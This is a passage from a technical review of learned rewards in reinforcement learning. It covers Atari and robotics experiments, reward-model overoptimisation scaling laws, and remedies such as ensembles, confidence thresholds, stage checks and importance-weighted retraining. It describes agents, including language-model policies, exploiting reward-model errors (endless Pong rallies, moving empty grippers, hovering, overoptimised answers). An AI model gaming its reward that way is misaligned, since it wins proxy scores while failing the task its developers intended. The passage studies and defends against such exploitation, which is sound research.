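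Correct rewards also changed what the agents learned. For agents without an exploration bonus, these rewards raised the share reaching the exit from 0 to 100%. But these agents learned more slowly than agents with only the exploration bonus, because the instructions led them down a ladder and over a conveyor belt. The exploring agents had learned to jump straight to a rope.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of error directly. One version of the reward omitted some true subgoal rewards, and the other kept them all but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at some other places on the map. The false rewards reduced performance more than the missing ones, probably because a missing reward only leaves the agent with less guidance, whereas a false one draws the policy towards a place where it collects more false rewards.

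The comparison does not show how much worse false positives are in general. The researchers varied the percentage of subgoals removed in one version and the percentage of the map covered in the other, and a given percentage of the map can include far more places than the same percentage of subgoals. They also acknowledge that choosing long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm. In easier tasks, some reward for a partly correct attempt may help exploration.

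The proposed remedy, BiMI, allows more false negatives in order to reduce false positives. It rewards an instruction only once, when the score passes a threshold that 90% of correct examples reach. From this reward it subtracts the share of steps in recent rollouts at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model classified "climb the ladder" as fulfilled at 30% of steps, the reward would be 0.7 instead of 1.

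BiMI raised the result for single frames in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, combining BiMI with the exploration bonus gave 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the result from 9.4 to 8.0, because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive, and BiMI treats frequent success as a sign of error.

### A style reward that is meant to change behaviour

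In computer animation, developers may add a learned reward precisely because it changes the best policy. Suppose a simulated person has to run to a target and the task reward measures only progress towards it. The best policy may flail its arms or hop, since nothing in the reward rules this out. *Adversarial motion priors*, the method that Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced in *AMP*, add a second reward for moving like the characters in a set of recorded motions:

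reward = 0.5 · task reward + 0.5 · style reward

If the task and style rewards are each weighted by 0.5, flailing with a task reward of 1 and a style reward of 0.2 earns 0.6 per step. A slower, natural run with a task reward of 0.8 and a style reward of 0.75 earns 0.775, so the character should run naturally. Potential-based shaping would be the wrong choice here because it would leave flailing optimal.

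The style reward comes from a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation. The discriminator receives two successive states of the character's body and learns to output 1 for recorded motions and −1 for the policy's motions. If its output is D, the style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²)

This gives a reward of 1 for D = 1, 0.75 for D = 0 and 0 for D = −1. When the policy's motions are indistinguishable from the recordings, the discriminator's best output is 0, so a perfect imitation receives 0.75.

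The discriminator continues to train alongside the policy, unlike the reward models used for most robots, which are frozen. If the policy finds an unnatural motion that scores well, that motion enters the discriminator's training data as a negative example and its score falls. This training can be unstable, so Peng and colleagues also train the discriminator on motions the policy produced earlier in training, which keeps it from overfitting to the latest ones. They also penalise it for reacting sharply to small changes in the recorded motions.

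They also restrict the discriminator's inputs to descriptions of the body's joints, velocities, hands and feet, leaving out the target, the ball and the obstacles. The discriminator therefore cannot give a motion a lower score merely because the character is doing a task that the recordings do not show. The restriction also removes many of the irrelevant details that the discriminators in Xu and Denil's experiments used to tell good rollouts from demonstrations.

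The method trained a simulated person, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus on tasks such as following a direction, dribbling a ball and crossing obstacles. The characters combined recorded movements without being told which to use when, and changing the recordings let them learn the same task in a different style. Simply adding the style reward to the task reward works partly because the task reward is also dense. A character that stands still in a natural pose can collect the style reward, but on a task such as running in a given direction it gives up task reward at every step. If the character received the task reward only once, for finishing, and the rollout then ended, the style reward could make it worthwhile to put off finishing, as progress scores do for the peg.

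## Limiting and detecting exploitation during training

Developers usually freeze a robot reward model before policy training begins, so any state it scores too highly keeps that score for the whole run. The first experiments with learned rewards in video games showed the consequences.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one test they collected them all at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies repeating the same sequence of shots. An untrained agent loses most points, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and few winning shots. The reward model would then have learned to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them.

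Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models on nine games. They trained agents with expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons, which a program supplied from the true game score. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen reward model did not work significantly better in any game than one that was still learning, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned return kept rising while the game score collapsed. Mistimed rewards were part of the problem. The learned rewards generally matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late.

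When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could mark an exploit as bad as soon as it appeared in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although the score sometimes dropped temporarily with reward models that were still being updated. Labeling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours of human time at their rate of 750 labels an hour.

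Human annotators also introduced errors. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile for the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes as a policy is trained to maximize a learned one. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a large "gold" reward model for language-model answers as the true score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels.

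They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting value when d is 5. The learned score continues to rise, so the peak can't be detected from it.

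Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned scores cannot explain the fall in the true score. Selection under such noise still raises the true score, as it did in the earlier example where the candidate behaviours really differed. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as systematic overrating of unusual answers.

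Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, so developers cannot yet predict how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons. The paper also notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so the problem does not depend on having a separate reward model.

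### What to record

The learned return does not show where the peak is, so a developer needs another measure of success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a vision-language model judged from video whether a simulated arm had finished assembling a nut. The model often reported success too early. The policy's learned reward rose during training, but in five runs the policy never completed the task.

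A useful log contains:

- the learned return and the task reward, as separate curves
- the success rate according to a source independent of the reward model, such as a force sensor, the simulator's record or a person
- the rate of each type of failure, with a category for failures that fit no existing label
- the average learned return for each of these outcomes
- the length of rollouts, which reveals hovering and padding
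- the KL distance from the initial policy, if the policy makes it possible to compute
- videos of the failed rollouts with the highest learned returns.

The failure rates matter even when success is rising, because success and wrong-object failures rose together in the drawer experiments.

Measuring these rates takes more test rollouts than robot studies usually run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one type of failure from 14% to 25%, a developer needs about 200 rollouts at each of the two checkpoints. At 15 seconds each, that is 50 minutes of robot time per checkpoint, not counting resets. Developers can collect this data more easily during training. In the real-robot experiments of *RARM*, an operator recorded success or failure after every training rollout, and could have noted the type of failure with little extra effort.

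### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest safeguard is to save the policy at regular intervals, test each checkpoint and keep the one with the highest independently measured success rate. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final retest, because choosing the highest score favors lucky results. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 50 test rollouts, the highest measured rate will be about 80% on average.

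A KL penalty is the usual alternative, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it did little more than early stopping. With or without the penalty, policies at the same KL distance had the same gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but it also raised the learned score at a given distance, which widened the gap between learned and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

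The penalty is still useful because it slows changes to the policy before anyone notices a problem, but its strength is hard to choose. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a limit that suits one algorithm may not suit another. Even a change that covers little KL distance can do much harm if it is in the wrong direction. If the initial policy rarely succeeds, a strong penalty also holds back useful changes.

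### Withholding doubtful rewards

A distance penalty applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar states. Other methods lower individual scores where the reward model is unreliable.

One way to limit exploitation is to combine an ensemble's outputs conservatively, for instance by taking the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the spread. Suppose three networks score a peg pressed against the board at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and a seated peg at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.9. Taking the lowest score gives the pressed peg 0.3 and the seated peg 0.9, which removes most of the false positive and barely lowers the reward for real success.

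The evidence for ensembles is mixed. Christiano and colleagues averaged the rewards from three networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most, but choosing clips this way made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than choosing clips at random. Averaging removed the worst relearning failures in the two-room grid, but even using the lowest reward in the ensemble did not stop Xu and Denil's policies from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

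Memory use and running time are also obstacles. In *RARM*'s measurements, Robometer used 13 GB of memory and took up to 0.1 seconds per frame, so five such models would need 66 GB and, if run one after another, up to half a second per frame.

*RARM* gets a measure of confidence from a single network, which compares two short clips and outputs how well their motion matches. The network learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with reversed clips among the negative examples. For a new task, a developer supplies one successful demonstration, which the system cuts into overlapping clips. Each clip j has a progress value equal to its relative position in time.

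During training, the system finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. The robot receives a reward of 1 if

match score ≥ mⱼ − 0.5, and progress of clip j > highest progress so far

and 0 otherwise. The threshold needs no failure data. The number mⱼ is the highest score that clip j reaches when the network compares it with the clips of its own demonstration. This matters because clips with a distinctive movement attract higher scores than uneventful ones, so a single threshold would be too loose for some and too strict for others.

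If mⱼ is 2.0, a rollout clip that scores 1.7 counts as progress, while one that scores 1.2 earns no reward and leaves the progress value unchanged. A robot that hovers also earns no reward, because the method rewards only new progress. However, a robot that drops the peg keeps the reward it has already received.

When one failed attempt at folding cloth was compared with one successful attempt, the failed one collected half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence threshold, and 1.89 times as much without it. This comparison covers only one pair of attempts, but training on two simulated tasks also went worse without the threshold, and worse again with a very strict threshold that rejected most real progress.

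On a real two-armed robot, *RARM* also compared rewards for improving the same initial policy. The table gives successes in 30 test rollouts after 90 training rollouts:

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | *RARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

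On the hand-over task, Robometer's dense reward did worse than the plain success signal, including after 30 and 60 training rollouts. This shows that an unreliable dense reward can be worse than having no dense reward. The large gains on the hand-over and shirt tasks are unlikely to be due to chance in testing, but another training run might have given different results.

A confidence threshold cannot filter out errors that the network makes with high confidence. For example, a peg pressed against the board may match the last clip of the demonstration very closely, and *RARM* reports difficulty with small contacts that are hard to see. Repetitive tasks such as wiping are also difficult because the same image occurs at several levels of progress. Robo-Dopamine's consistency check also misses high-confidence errors.

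### Checking a stage before paying for it

Some false positives are predictable enough to check for specifically. In *stage leakage*, the reward model gives the reward for carrying an object even though the robot has not grasped it, so the policy learns to move an empty gripper to the target.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into K stages. A vision-language model marks the stages in 30 expert videos, and one network learns to recognise the current stage k, counted from 0, while another estimates the progress p within it. Until the task succeeds, the reward at each step is

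(k + p) / K

Suppose the stages are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. An empty gripper above the target can look like the placing stage, with k = 3, and the reward would then be at least 0.75. The system therefore includes a small network that predicts from the image whether the gripper holds the object firmly. Until the network detects a firm grip, k cannot pass the grasping stage, so the reward stays at or below 0.5. The system also resets k to 0 if the images look unlike the expert videos.

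When Yang, Chen and colleagues removed the grasp check in two simulated tasks, the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. With the full system, policies learned 14 simulated tasks and sometimes did as well as policies trained on hand-written rewards, but they picked up a cube only 63% of the time, compared with 96% for the hand-written reward. On a real arm, the researchers only scored recorded videos. The failures received low rewards, but no policy was trained on those rewards, so the test could not show whether a policy would find failures that receive high ones.

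The check covers one known mistake, and it relies on the same camera. Measuring the gripper's opening or the force on its fingers would be more independent. Resetting the stage when an image is unfamiliar also withholds reward from good but unusual solutions, and the method assumes that the stages come in a fixed order. It also doesn't rule out hovering in the last stage, because the agent still receives reward for each state.

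### Retraining as the policy moves

These safeguards don't change the reward model itself. The most direct way to correct it is to have people compare clips from the current policy, as Ibarz and colleagues did. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's behavior.

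They work with language models. The comparisons come from pairs of answers by the initial policy π₁, so ordinary training finds the reward model that best fits that policy's answers. If the network cannot match human preferences everywhere, this may not be the best fit for the current policy πᵢ, even with unlimited data. *Importance weighting* corrects for the difference. It multiplies the training loss for each pair of answers a and b by

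w = [πᵢ(a) · πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) · π₁(b)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write answer a and twice as likely to write answer b, the pair gets a weight of six. If both answers have become half as likely, its weight is one quarter. With enough data, the weighted average equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would produce.

The system trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and then resumes training the policy. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one, because the retrained reward model should be accurate near the latest policy.

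Large weights make the estimate noisy because a few pairs then dominate training. One part of the paper's error bound is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W grows tenfold, keeping this part constant takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights drastically by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

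In a summarisation task, a gold model preferred the trained policy's summaries to reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with two rounds of retraining, averaged over three runs. A separate comparison with single runs suggests where the gain came from:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
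| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference, with the reward model unchanged, produced about two thirds of the total gain. This is not surprising given how flat the weights were. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

The method has further problems for robots. It needs the probability of each recorded behaviour under both policies, which diffusion policies do not readily provide. Small differences in probability also multiply over a rollout, so if each of 150 actions becomes 5% more likely, the whole rollout becomes about 1,500 times as likely. Reweighting also cannot supply missing comparisons. If the old clips never show the peg against the board, the reward model still has no examples of that contact to learn from.

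### Adapting to a new domain without new labels

If the shift comes from a new environment, a developer may have plenty of unlabelled data from it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such data in a method called DIAL, which takes labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English answers, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean answers.

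A language model turns each answer into a list of internal features. From these, one output, the reward head, learns the source comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Another output, the critic, learns to give source answers higher values than target answers, under a limit on how sharply its values may change. The difference between its average values estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. The language model trains to reduce this distance, so that the critic can no longer separate the domains. The theory behind it gives the bound

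target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · distance

where K limits how fast the reward can change. With a source error of 0.30, K = 1 and a distance of 0.2, the target error is at most 0.40.

Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% for the transfer from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for that from tidy to messy internet text. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, it rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. These figures measure choices between fixed pairs of answers, so they don't measure how well the reward would resist exploitation by a policy trained on it.

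The same approach could in principle align labelled simulator images with unlabelled real ones, but the two sets would need a similar mix of good and bad behaviour. If the simulated images mostly show seated pegs and the real ones mostly show jammed pegs, making the two sets indistinguishable could erase the difference that the reward depends on.

### Rewriting the instruction

A clearer instruction can sometimes help a vision-language model judge success more accurately. After the failed nut-assembly run, Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward, which uses three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the instruction before policy training.

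The system cuts each demonstration off at every possible frame, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second vision-language model sees examples that the first one judged wrongly and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new version if it raises

share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 · share of finished clips judged correctly

and repeats this 100 times. The small weight makes false positives far more costly than missed successes. On a task of moving a can, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. The objective rose from 0.749 to about 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, also well above the original, so the search can easily get stuck there. Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times from different starting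 points and keep the best result.

The trade was worthwhile, because policies trained with the new instructions succeeded up to 40% more often in simulation. On a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 rollouts was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about as high as with a hand-written success test. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that false rewards did more harm than missing ones.

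The method can overfit to its few demonstrations. One instruction it found described a blue stick as red, which suited the way the model processed those images but might fail under different lighting. The negative examples also all show successful attempts before completion. They teach the model not to reward a lid in mid-air, but none shows a lid on the wrong pot. A developer can cover such cases by adding clips of staged failures.

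### From symptom to remedy

Scoring errors and a changed objective can look the same in a training log, with the learned return rising while success does not. To tell which is responsible, a developer can take a failed rollout with a high return and a successful one, replace the learned scores with correct ones by hand, and recompute both returns. If the failed rollout still earns more, more accurate scores will not fix the problem, and the developer has to change how the rewards are combined. If the successful rollout now earns more, the reward model's scoring errors caused the problem.

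| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it from the others | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned return rises, success stays near zero | False positives | With hand-corrected scores, the successful rollout earns more than the failed one | Add the exploited failures to the training data or rewrite the instruction, then restart from an earlier policy |
| Rollouts grow longer and the robot stops near the goal | The added reward has changed the best policy | With hand-corrected scores, stopping still earns more than finishing | Potential-based shaping, with the potential set to zero at the end |
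| Success and one type of failure rise together | The reward model does not distinguish that failure from success | That failure's average score is close to the average for successes and above that of the rollouts it replaces | Train a success classifier on labelled examples of both |
| Success rises, then falls while the learned return still rises | The policy has moved away from the reward model's data | The model ranks the initial policy's rollouts well and recent ones badly | Return to the best checkpoint and collect comparisons from recent rollouts |
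| Scores are wrong from the first real rollout | The real environment differs from the training environment | The same staged state gets different scores in simulation and reality | Adapt the model on real successes and failures, or translate the images |
| Learned return and success both stay flat | The confidence threshold is too strict, or the policy never reaches a rewarded state | Score a successful demonstration: a low total points to the threshold, a high one to exploration | Loosen the threshold, or add demonstrations and human corrections |
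| The first policy succeeds, but a new one fails on the same frozen reward | The reward model has overfitted to skilled behaviour | It ranks clips of skilled behaviour well and clips of beginners badly | Add clips from every stage of training |
| Recorded success is high, but videos show something else | The task reward itself is faulty | A person's judgment disagrees with the recorded successes | Correct the success test before changing the learned reward |
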